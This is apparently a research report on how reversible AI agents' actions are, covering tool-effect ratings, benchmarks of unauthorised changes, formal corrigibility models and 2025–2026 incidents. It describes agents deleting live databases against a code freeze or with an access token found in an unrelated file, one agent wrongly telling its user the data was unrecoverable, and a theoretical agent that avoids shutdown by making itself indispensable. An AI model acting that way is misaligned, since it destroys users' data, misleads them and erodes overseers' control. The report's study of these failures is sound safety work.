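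With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their five classes separate out effects that are hard to recover from, meaning that recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. They rated 333 tools as having no effect on external state. Of the other 203, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible.

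Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe than the originals. The mismatches were concentrated in the middle of the scale.

| Original class | Tools reviewed | Same rating in the review |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 |
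| Restorable | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The two sets of ratings agreed in 58 of 68 cases at the two ends of the scale and in 17 of 80 cases in the three middle classes. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this was not a test of independent agreement, since one of them did the review and AI helped with both sets of ratings. They trace some of the differences to assumptions about outside observers and about who can carry out the recovery, the second and third conditions for exact restoration. Of the 31 tools first rated restorable, only one kept that rating after the review, so overseers shouldn't rely on a "restorable" label until they have tested the recovery themselves.

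Answers are more consistent when the question is simply whether an action is destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different developers this question about 366 tools, and the models agreed on 89%. Two people then labelled a sample. Of the 56 tools they were sure about, their joint label matched the models' final label on 51. The models had labelled the other five destructive, but the people judged them reversible or harmless. A yes-or-no label is enough to decide when to ask for approval, but not to determine whether overseers can get a refund.

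MCP also lets tool providers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and 118 differed from their ratings. Most of the matches were tools that change nothing, and only 83 of the 178 tools they rated as having some effect matched (47%). All 13 compensable tools differed, because MCP's labels can't express compensation. Ten tools they rated irreversible had read-only labels. Their ratings are drafts, so a difference doesn't show whether the label or the rating is wrong.

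Many tools have no such labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of 98,291 tools had a label that usefully indicated whether the tool was destructive.

### How often agents take irreversible actions, and get them wrong

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best data from a developer, covering 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made with Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude labeled each call in isolation, and people did not check most of the labels. The sample mixes real use with tests, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to reverse.

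Irreversible calls are rare, but agents make many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of taking at least one irreversible action. Real calls aren't independent, so many long tasks will include no irreversible action and others will include several.

An irreversible action does no harm if it was the right one, so overseers also need to know how often agents make unwanted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the developers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared that list with what the agent did. Across 11 models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs included at least one unauthorised change. In one task, a user asked the agent to answer a client's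 complaint. Four of the 11 models answered it and then added an unrequested comment to a related support ticket.

The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The developers that appear in both this test and Yao and colleagues' study have all since released newer models. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. In 38.8% of runs on these tasks, the agent acted when it should have asked what the user meant, for example which of two emails a request referred to. On tasks with a clear request, the agent also made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of successful runs.

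SABENCH measures authorisation, not harm or reversibility, so an unnecessary comment counts the same as an email to the wrong client. But in half of the runs with an unauthorised change (7.6% of all runs), someone outside the workspace could see it. Those changes may fail the third condition for exact restoration. What a user has authorised is also partly a matter of judgement. Three people checked 106 of the changes and reached a clear majority on 78, agreeing with the program on 72 of those.

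Multiplying 15.2% by 0.8% would not give a sound estimate of how often agents make irreversible errors, because the first figure is a share of runs and the second is a share of single calls. Agents may also be more or less careful with irreversible actions than with others.

### Classifying the purchasing agent's effects

The purchasing agent took four actions, but a single action can have effects in more than one class. The table applies the three conditions from the position of the company's staff on day ten.

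| Effect | Earlier state on record? | Can staff write it back? | Outsiders unaffected? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | Yes | No, the supplier must agree | No | Compensable, for a $15,000 fee |
| Rounding rule in the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversible |
| Sales at wrongly rounded prices | Yes | No | No | Compensable, with refunds |
| 3,000 overwritten customer records | Only with a backup | Yes | Yes, if no outsider has received them | Reversible with a backup |
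| False safety claim | Yes | Yes, on the website | No | Irreversible for readers the company can't reach |

The customer records are the hardest to classify. Without a backup, staff may be able to rebuild some of them from old invoices, which would make those records compensable, but the rest would be lost. If the billing software has already sent bills based on the wrong records, restoring the database won't correct those bills, which must each be corrected separately.

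Some of these effects are likely to get worse while the overseers decide what to do. The product page gains readers every hour, so they should take it down first. They should then copy any backup from before day seven to somewhere it won't expire, and ask the supplier to stop work before it buys materials and the cancellation fee goes up.

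## What theories of corrigibility assume about the world at shutdown

Most formal models of shutdown leave out effects that outlast the agent, such as the purchasing agent's supply contract. They give the switched-off state a fixed value, usually zero, whatever the agent did beforehand. This simplification lets researchers study whether an agent would resist shutdown, but it assumes that a successful shutdown leaves nothing to clean up.

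### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that could disable its own off switch. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. Its goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, which gives U.
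- It can propose the plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

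Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −10 with equal odds. Acting at once has an expected value of 0, while waiting has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The switch is therefore worth 5, because it lets the human block the bad plan.

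"The Off-Switch Game" sets the value of the switched-off state to zero "without loss of generality". This is valid in a game with a single move, since adding the same number to every outcome changes nobody's decision. But a real agent has usually been working for some time when its overseers try to switch it off, and its earlier actions can make stopping worse than it would have been at the start.

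### When switching off has a cost

Now suppose that, because of what the agent has already done, the switched-off state is worth −c instead of 0. The human will press the switch only if U is below −c. For c between 0 and 10, the switch is worth:

E[max(U, −c)] − E[U] = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−c) − 0 = 5 − c/2

| Cost of switching off (c) | Value of the switch | What a rational human does if the plan is bad |
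|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Switches off and loses nothing |
| 4 | 3 | Switches off and loses 4 |
| 10 | 0 | Loses 10 either way |
| 16 | 0 | Lets the plan go ahead and loses 10 |

Once c reaches 10, the switch still works and the agent still obeys it, but the human gains nothing by pressing it.

Only some of an agent's past effects add to c, the cost of stopping it. Suppose the purchasing agent has taken over the factory's daily orders and deleted the old ordering system. Switching the agent off would then stop production, and that loss counts toward c. The $15,000 fee for cancelling the supply contract does not, because the company faces it whether or not the agent is running. The fee lowers every outcome by the same amount, so the switch is still worth 5.

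Human error makes a loss from stopping more dangerous. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the switch is worth 4 − c/2, which reaches zero at c = 8. When c is between 8 and 10, a helpful robot would do better, on average, by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this can happen even when switching off causes no loss, if the robot is confident enough about what the human wants. They give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

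*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes the related result that, if the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. The paper leaves repeated interaction, the setting in which the cost c would build up, to future work. Researchers have known about this cost for years. Hadfield-Menell's slides *The Off Switch* list "Expensive to turn agent off" among the challenges of designing an off switch.

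### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues make a similar simplification in their first model, where an agent takes one action, learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. If they have, the agent scores a fixed high value for shutting down and a fixed low value for anything else. The first action changes neither value, so an agent that has signed ten bad contracts scores the same for shutting down as one that has signed none.

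They later drop this simplification and let the shutdown score, U_S, depend on the first action. However, utility indifference, the main method they examine for removing the incentive to resist shutdown, cancels out that dependence. Armstrong (2010) introduced the method in *Utility indifference* with the scenario of an AI wired to explosives and a person with a finger on the detonator. A normal AI would have a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it gains nothing by preventing the explosion.

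In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its normal score U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation f, which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The compensation gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent can't gain by changing the chance of a press. The compensation also removes any reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose the purchasing agent can choose between a supply contract with a $15,000 cancellation fee and one that costs $100 more but allows free cancellation.

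| | $15,000 cancellation fee | Free cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if nobody presses the button | 20,000 | 19,900 |
| Shutdown score U_S | −15,000 | 0 |
| Compensation f | 35,000 | 19,900 |
| Total score if somebody presses the button | 20,000 | 19,900 |

The agent chooses the contract with the fee because it scores 100 more in both cases. If the fee were $15 million, the compensation would rise to match and the choice would be the same. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will accept any loss in the shutdown case for even the smallest gain in the normal case. They were concerned about an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and makes no effort to have the machinery respond to a shutdown command. The proof holds for any kind of loss, so it also applies to contracts and databases.

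Carey and Everitt describe a later variant, causal indifference, that does prepare for shutdown. The agent adds up its scores in two imagined worlds, one where the human lets it continue and one where the human requests shutdown, and treats the chance of each world as fixed. With equal weights, the contract with the fee scores 20,000 − 15,000 = 5,000 and the contract with free cancellation scores 19,900, so the agent chooses free cancellation. It makes this choice only if the shutdown score includes the fee. In Carey and Everitt's analysis, the shutdown score only penalizes failing to shut down, and with that score the agent would go back to the contract with the fee.

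### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's own theory makes the state of the world at shutdown an explicit condition. In their model, the agent makes a first decision. The human observes some of the results and either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1). The agent then makes a second decision, and the system either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running. The human's utility U depends on the outcome. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

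1. **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would never normally make.
2. **Vigilance:** if E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H], then H = 0. Here pa_H is the information the human has when deciding, and U_{S=0} is the utility if the system shuts down. The human must request shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and the agent must make sure that this happens, for instance by not hiding what it has done.
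3. **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. The expected utility of shutting the system down is at least zero.

The caution condition concerns external state. Zero represents a neutral level of utility, which for the purchasing agent could be the company's position before it installed the agent. If the agent's effects would leave the company below that level after a shutdown, the agent isn't cautious, even if it obeys promptly.

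Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions together guarantee that the human does at least as well as the neutral level. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the agent obeys. When the human makes no request, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore gets at least the expected utility of shutdown, which caution ensures is zero or more. Their guarantee for agents that shut down when needed without waiting for a request also requires caution.

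An agent can fail the caution condition while the human still benefits from it. In the modified off-switch game, the agent stops being cautious as soon as c rises above zero, but the human benefits until c reaches 10. An agent can also meet the condition while risking a large loss, because caution is averaged over all possible outcomes. An agent with a 90% chance of leaving the company $1,000 better off at shutdown and a 10% chance of leaving it $5,000 worse off has an expected value of 900 − 500 = $400, so it passes if the company cares only about average profit. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function U already includes any aversion to risk, so a company that fears large losses would have to include that aversion in U.

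### The agent that makes itself indispensable

Carey and Everitt added a caution requirement because an agent could otherwise keep the human fully informed, obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making it so harmful that the human won't request it.

Suppose, for example, that the purchasing agent that deleted the old ordering system now overpays suppliers by $5,000 a week, but switching it off would halt production and cost $20,000 a week. The overseers know both figures. Vigilance requires them to request shutdown only if keeping the agent running is worse than shutting it down, so they leave it running. The agent is obedient and its overseers are vigilant, but the company still loses $5,000 a week.

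An alternative condition, non-obstruction, doesn't rule this out. Carey and Everitt take the idea from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with it as with shutdown, and would still do so after a change of mind:

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], for every change in the human's values and behaviour within a given set

The purchasing agent passes the non-obstruction test because losing $5,000 is better than losing $20,000. If the overseers changed their minds and decided that stopping was worth the loss, the agent would obey, and the outcome would be exactly the same as under shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the human less vigilant.

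Non-obstruction fails to detect the problem because it compares the agent with shutdown, and the agent has made the consequences of shutdown worse. Caution does detect it, because it compares shutdown with a fixed level of zero, and −$20,000 is below that.

### Why caution is hard to specify

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest task reward among those that meet all three conditions. If any policy meets them, the algorithm finds a shutdown instructable one. But it needs U, the human's true utility function, to check caution, and as they acknowledge, designers who had U could simply build an agent to maximise it. Instructions would then be unnecessary, or at least much less useful. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the agent's goal, so a method that needs a correct goal as input doesn't solve the problem.

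If staff can restore a file exactly, with negligible effort and expense, the restored file has the same value as the original under any utility function, so nobody needs to know U to see that the edit did no lasting harm. If an effect can only be compensated for, somebody has to judge whether the compensation is enough. A company can probably work out fair compensation for a cancelled contract, but it would struggle to do so for an injury to a reader who trusted a false safety claim.

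A designer who knows little about human values could therefore still require every effect to be reversible, but then the purchasing agent could not sign any binding contract. Carey and Everitt suggest using existing penalties that favour small or reversible effects, such as attainable utility preservation, as a stand-in for caution.

An agent that inherits damage may also be unable to satisfy caution. Suppose the overseers replace the purchasing agent on day ten but keep the company's position on day one as the zero level. If the contract and the safety claim have caused a loss that nobody can recover, and the new agent can't earn enough to offset it before a shutdown, then no policy meets the condition and the algorithm has no solution. The overseers could move the zero level to the company's position on day ten, but that would write off the loss.

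### A separate term for irreversible actions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid relying on the human's utility function by giving the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The weights are set far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure on the other four. The score for irreversible changes is:

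U₄ = −(1/k) × Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Each uᵢ is one of k auxiliary measures of the state of the world, such as whether the power supply still works. The agent's belief about the world is b before its action and b′ afterwards, so U₄ is the negative of the average expected change in these measures.

With suitable measures, this score would discourage the purchasing agent from signing the supply contract, but it wouldn't encourage the agent to repair the damage afterwards. The comparison begins just before the current action, so a contract signed yesterday is already part of the starting point. The formula also penalizes changes in either direction, so restoring a lost option would lower the score too.

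In Nayebi's model, unlike in the off-switch game, the value of the switched-off state can depend on the state of the world. But the proof that the agent benefits the human assumes caution only in the agent's starting state. That is enough in the single-step version, where the agent has done nothing before shutdown, but in the multi-step version it may have taken many actions by then. Switching off the purchasing agent on day one would have done no harm, so the example meets Nayebi's caution condition. That doesn't show that switching it off on day ten would also be harmless.

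An optional part of the multi-step model also assumes that the switched-off state has a positive value. To make late shutdown less attractive, Nayebi suggests multiplying that value by 1 − L, where L measures how much control the human has lost. If the value is +10 and L is 0.5, the result is +5, as intended. But if earlier damage has made the value −10, the result is −5, which makes late shutdown more attractive.

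The main multi-step theorem limits the chance that the agent will ever lie, act without approval or take an irreversible step. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B bounds the agent's score at each step and γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the current one. The margin for irreversible changes is always less than B/4, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future this steeply could hardly plan a ten-day purchasing project, so the theorem doesn't cover the agents whose past effects matter most.

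### Accepting updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, concentrates on whether an agent accepts changes to its goal, and treats shutdown as a special case. The method takes an existing goal and builds a corrigible version of it as follows:

1. Give the agent the option to reject any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
2. For each action, estimate how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action and rejected updates.
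3. Reward the agent immediately with that estimate, whether or not it actually rejects updates, and add a small bonus if it accepts them.

Suppose an action is worth 10 if nobody interferes, and unplugging the off switch first would lower that value by 1. Under the new goal, the action is worth 10 plus the bonus if the agent accepts updates, and unplugging the switch first still lowers the value by 1. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone and accepts the update.

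Hudson writes that the method covers only the first of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, and that the original goal can cover vigilance and caution. That could work, but the goal would need to penalize hard-to-reverse actions directly. The estimate in step 2 assumes that the agent rejects updates, so a goal that counted damage only if the agent were shut down would not affect the estimate.

In one of Hudson's experiments with simple grid worlds, an agent earns rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. Ideally, the agent behaves as if there were no updates and accepts them when they come, and Hudson's method came closest to this. The experiment doesn't score what happens to the unripe fruit the agent has already picked.

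Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do permanent damage before an update arrives. He also raises the possibility that society could come to depend so heavily on AI systems that shutting them down would do more harm than leaving them running, which is the problem of the indispensable agent on a much larger scale. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds a proof that the method gives agents an incentive to allow overrides in the middle of an action. Such an override could stop an agent just before it signs a contract. This version also reports tests on language models as well as grid worlds.

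### Making correctability the whole goal

In another approach, corrigibility is the agent's only goal rather than an addition to a task. The agent treats itself as possibly flawed and tries to keep its overseers able to find and fix its mistakes. External state then matters to the agent directly, because overseers can't fix a mistake that nobody can reverse. Such an agent would prefer actions that are easy to undo, check before making lasting changes, and report what it changed. If the overseers told it to stop halfway through a job, it might ask whether to tidy up first.

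This proposal comes closest to what the overseers need on day ten, which is an agent that helps with repairs as well as accepting correction. The agent should usually obey an order to take an irreversible action if the overseers understand the consequences. It values reversibility only because it keeps the overseers in control, so it could ignore a serious harm to outsiders that didn't affect their control. The idea is much harder to turn into a formula or a reliable training method than to describe, and it has no guarantee comparable to Carey and Everitt's.

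### What developers ask of their models

Developers of current models rely on written guidance that appeals to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith apply their rule against undermining human oversight to orders to stop a particular action. They argue that because training is imperfect, people need to be able to correct a model's flaws before these spread or harm the world. They also write that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to powerful AI, but this describes Anthropic's mission and isn't an instruction about particular tool calls.

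The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), separates mistakes about what the user wants from mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and ask questions where appropriate. To limit the damage from execution errors, it should, among other things, control side effects and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same idea to agents, which should fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

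The advice to ask questions might have helped the purchasing agent, but only if something in its instruction file had looked wrong. These passages cover actions the model hasn't yet taken and depend on it to notice which effects will last.

### Three meanings of shutdown

An agent that obeys a shutdown request still needs to know what to do. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition doesn't settle this, because S has only two values and the formula sets no time limit. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* describes a button that makes an AI "safely cease action and suspend itself to disk". This requires the AI both to stop and to do so safely, but an agent in the middle of a job may not be able to stop immediately and safely.

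Suppose the overseers had stopped the purchasing agent on day seven, when it had overwritten 1,800 of the 3,000 customer records.

| Meaning of shutdown | What the agent does | What it leaves behind | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Makes no further changes | 1,800 new records and 1,200 old ones | Other software may misread the mixture |
| Reach a safe state first | Finishes or reverses the batch, then stops | A consistent database | A faulty agent keeps acting after the order to stop |
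| Hand control back | Gives staff a list of its changes, open tasks and passwords, then stops | A mixed database, with staff who know how to manage it | The agent's list may be wrong or incomplete |

Soares and colleagues use the example of an agent constructing a building to discuss whether an agent should stop at once or first reach a safe state. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. They also warn that an agent ordered to dispose of dangerous materials might do so in a harmful way that nobody intended. Carey and Everitt similarly note that directly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, an agent should stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user".

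Whether overseers should halt an agent at once or let it reach a safe state first depends on why they are stopping it. Suppose that halting at once would cause $8,000 of damage to the customer database. Letting the agent reach a safe state would avoid this, but with probability p the agent's fault would also affect the clean-up and cause $20,000 of damage. Reaching a safe state is better on average if 20,000 × p < 8,000, or p < 40%. Overseers who are stopping a healthy agent for maintenance can let it finish the clean-up. If they suspect that the agent is faulty, they should usually halt it and leave the clean-up to someone else. A single stop button doesn't let them choose, so they need at least two commands, and they should decide in advance which one to use in an emergency.

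### Corrigibility or low impact?

Researchers could treat an agent's past effects as part of corrigibility or as part of a separate problem, usually called low impact, which is how to build agents that change no more of the world than their task requires. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human guarantees the other, which supports treating past effects separately.

A narrow definition is also easier to test. Overseers can get some evidence of obedience by pressing the shutdown button, but to check caution they have to evaluate everything the agent has changed. A definition that included every kind of lasting harm would come close to requiring that the agent do nothing wrong, whereas researchers began studying corrigibility because they expected agents to make mistakes.

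One argument for including past effects is that the indispensable agent takes away its overseers' control without ever disobeying them. If the purpose of corrigibility is to let people stop an agent when they need to, a definition that counts this agent as corrigible is incomplete. Defenders of a narrow definition could reply that the overseers can still choose to stop the agent, and that stopping it merely has worse consequences than before. But at c = 10 in the modified off-switch game, a working switch is worth no more than a broken one.

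The modified game suggests how to separate corrigibility from low impact. If an effect makes stopping worse than continuing, it reduces the overseers' control and so belongs to corrigibility. A loss that is the same whether the agent runs or stops belongs to low impact, because it doesn't change the value of the switch. Carey and Everitt's caution covers both kinds, because it compares the state after shutdown with a fixed level.

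By this test, the purchasing agent's four actions over the original ten days all fall under the problem of low impact, because their effects cost the company the same whether the agent is shut down or keeps running. Deleting the old ordering system would also have been a failure of corrigibility, even if the agent had accepted every order to stop.

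## Databases and code repositories

Two of the purchasing agent's mistakes, the overwritten customer records and the new rounding rule, should be easier to repair than a signed contract or a published page, because old versions of databases and code usually exist somewhere. But the repair still depends on which copies survive and on what other people have changed since.

### How a database keeps its past

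Databases group changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. A program can cancel the changes with a rollback command only before it commits the transaction (makes it final). An agent may never get the chance to use this command. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents update SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The tool committed each update before it returned a result, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel.

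Once a change is final, recovery depends on backups and the transaction log. A backup is a copy of the whole database at one moment. The transaction log is a running list of changes, which many databases write before they alter the data itself so that they can recover from a crash. Operators who keep both can rebuild the database as it stood at almost any moment:

state at time t = last backup before t + every logged change from that backup up to t

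Suppose a manufacturer backs up its customer database at 2 a.m. every day, and an AI agent overwrites the records at 3 p.m. Staff can load that day's backup onto a separate server and replay the database's log of changes up to 2:59 p.m. Engineers call this point-in-time recovery. Without the log, the manufacturer would lose 13 hours of legitimate changes.

Operators delete old logs and backups to save space. If this company kept them for only two days, every remaining copy would contain the agent's values by day ten. A replica, which is a second live copy that takes over if the main server fails, normally doesn't help either, because it copies every change from the main server within moments, including the wrong ones.

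### Four deletions

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what happens to these copies when an agent deletes data.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted his database of business contacts even though he had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

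On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was working in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway, and did so with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database.

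In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") how the agent lost the data. It ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, that needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma wiped that database and rebuilt its structure from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared completely.

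On November 4, 2026, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

| Incident | What the agent deleted | Its message afterwards | What people recovered | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A database of business contacts | Recovery was impossible | The data | Replit's rollback feature |
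| PocketOS | The live database, with the backups attached to it | It had guessed instead of checking | A three-month-old version, then all the data | An old backup, then probably Railway's offsite copies |
| Personal website | The contents of all 22 tables | It had destroyed the database and was to blame | Part of the data | Backups and other sources |
| Law professor | A syllabus and a year of notes | It had been careless | The files | Dropbox's version history |

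The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the agent working on the website did its damage within ten minutes. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second, in a September 2026 case whose only source is a since-deleted Reddit post. Nobody can read an agent's output and stop it in time when it works that fast.

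People noticed these deletions quickly because an app stops working without its data. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The purchasing agent's mistake was harder to notice because a customer record with a plausible but wrong category causes no error message, and nobody found the problem for three days.

### Copies outside the agent's reach

In these cases, people recovered data from copies that the agent hadn't deleted, usually in another company's systems, rather than by changing the agent.

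PocketOS is the clearest example because its data had been copied in several ways. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

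Customers who had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the database restored from the old backup, but Stripe still had their accounts and kept billing them. Elnozahy and colleagues describe this kind of inconsistent state, in which one system has rolled back and another hasn't. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's in places. According to that account, the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab implies but doesn't state that Railway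 restored the data from these offsite copies. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full". By the time the data was recovered, PocketOS had put the old backup into service, so any bookings made in the meantime would have had to be merged with the recovered data.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. On either account, the token let the agent delete the live data, but at least one complete copy survived.

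Lemkin's data survived, although the agent had told him it was gone. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he first reported that rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database, and then that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) wrote that he recovered the data manually, but the engineer Vanlightly agrees with Lemkin that the rollback worked and notes that Lemkin had to go against the agent's advice. Overseers should therefore check with the service provider before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone, and avoid writing to the affected system until they have an answer.

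Replit's rollback restores a checkpoint of the whole project. According to the documentation that The Stack quoted, this discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. The restored agent therefore has no record of the deletion it has just caused.

The website's developer had to rebuild the site and fill in much of its content again, although some of the data existed in backups or elsewhere.

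The broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of a television series' finished edit and blamed human error and a failed backup, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Earlier, widely repeated coverage had blamed an AI agent. Prada (2026) repeated that claim from a Swedish newspaper in October 2026, in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, but the launch slipped into 2027. They would have had the same footage and the same work to do if an agent had deleted the edit.

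These incidents can't show how often people recover deleted data. Most of the accounts began as posts by the people affected, and dramatic losses attract more attention than recoveries.

### What the providers changed

Re-prompting an agent may not prevent another deletion. The PocketOS agent already had an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless a user asked for them. Afterwards, it quoted that instruction to Crane and wrote that deleting a database was far worse. Crane concluded that the safeguards have to be in the systems an agent acts on, since a model may not follow the instructions it is given.

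Both providers changed their own systems. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code. Railway already let customers cancel a deletion made through its website within 48 hours, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and also delayed the deletion of backups.

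The delay works by scheduling the deletion as a job that runs later. In the code Abdelwahab describes in another post, a request that lacks the delay setting, or details such as the user's identity, still deletes the volume immediately. A safer design would delay the deletion whenever information is missing.

A 48-hour delay on deletions would not have saved the purchasing agent's customer records, because the overseers did not find the mistake until three days later. The delay also would not have applied, because the agent overwrote the records instead of deleting them.

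### Restoring old data without losing new data

Even when a good copy exists, restoring it can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four text files. In each test an agent edited the file, and in some of them a colleague then made a further edit. The researchers compared three ways of removing the agent's edit:

- They restored the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit.
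- They restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit.
- They used a three-way merge, which compares the agent's version with both the saved copy and the current file. It removes what the agent changed and keeps what the colleague changed. If the two changes overlap, it stops and leaves the decision to a person.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
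|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

All four files gave the same results. In further tests, the saved copy was unavailable, and the software blocked the agent's edit.

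Waghmare and Sufi found in SQLite that undoing an agent's action can also erase another user's later work. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the researchers then deleted the table to undo the agent's action. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the other user's row was gone. A recovery test that only compares the restored data with the original would count this as a success, so they argue that such tests should also check whether later legitimate work has survived.

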